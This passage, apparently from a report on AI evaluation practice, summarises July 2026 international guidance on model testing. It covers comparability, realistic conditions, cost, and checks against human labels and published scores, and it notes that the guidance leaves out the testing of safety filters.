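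The International Network based its July 2026 guidance on that draft and took three design principles from it: results should be comparable, test conditions should resemble real use, and costs should be controlled. These principles can conflict, as they do in the shop's suite, where re-scoring makes results comparable, live traffic is closest to real use, and replay costs least. The guidance recommends repeating trials, checking any judge against human labels, and calculating how many test items are needed, but gives no target number.

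Under the guidance, evaluators should also compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large difference, because a provider may serve a model in a degraded state. The shop could do this before adopting a new filter by running the filter on a public dataset for which its developer has reported a score.

The guidance, however, focuses on model capabilities and explicitly excludes safeguard testing. Its advice on logs, repeats and human checks applies just as well to a safety filter, but the guidance doesn't specify how many unsafe replies to keep, how old a verdict may be or what miss rate to accept.
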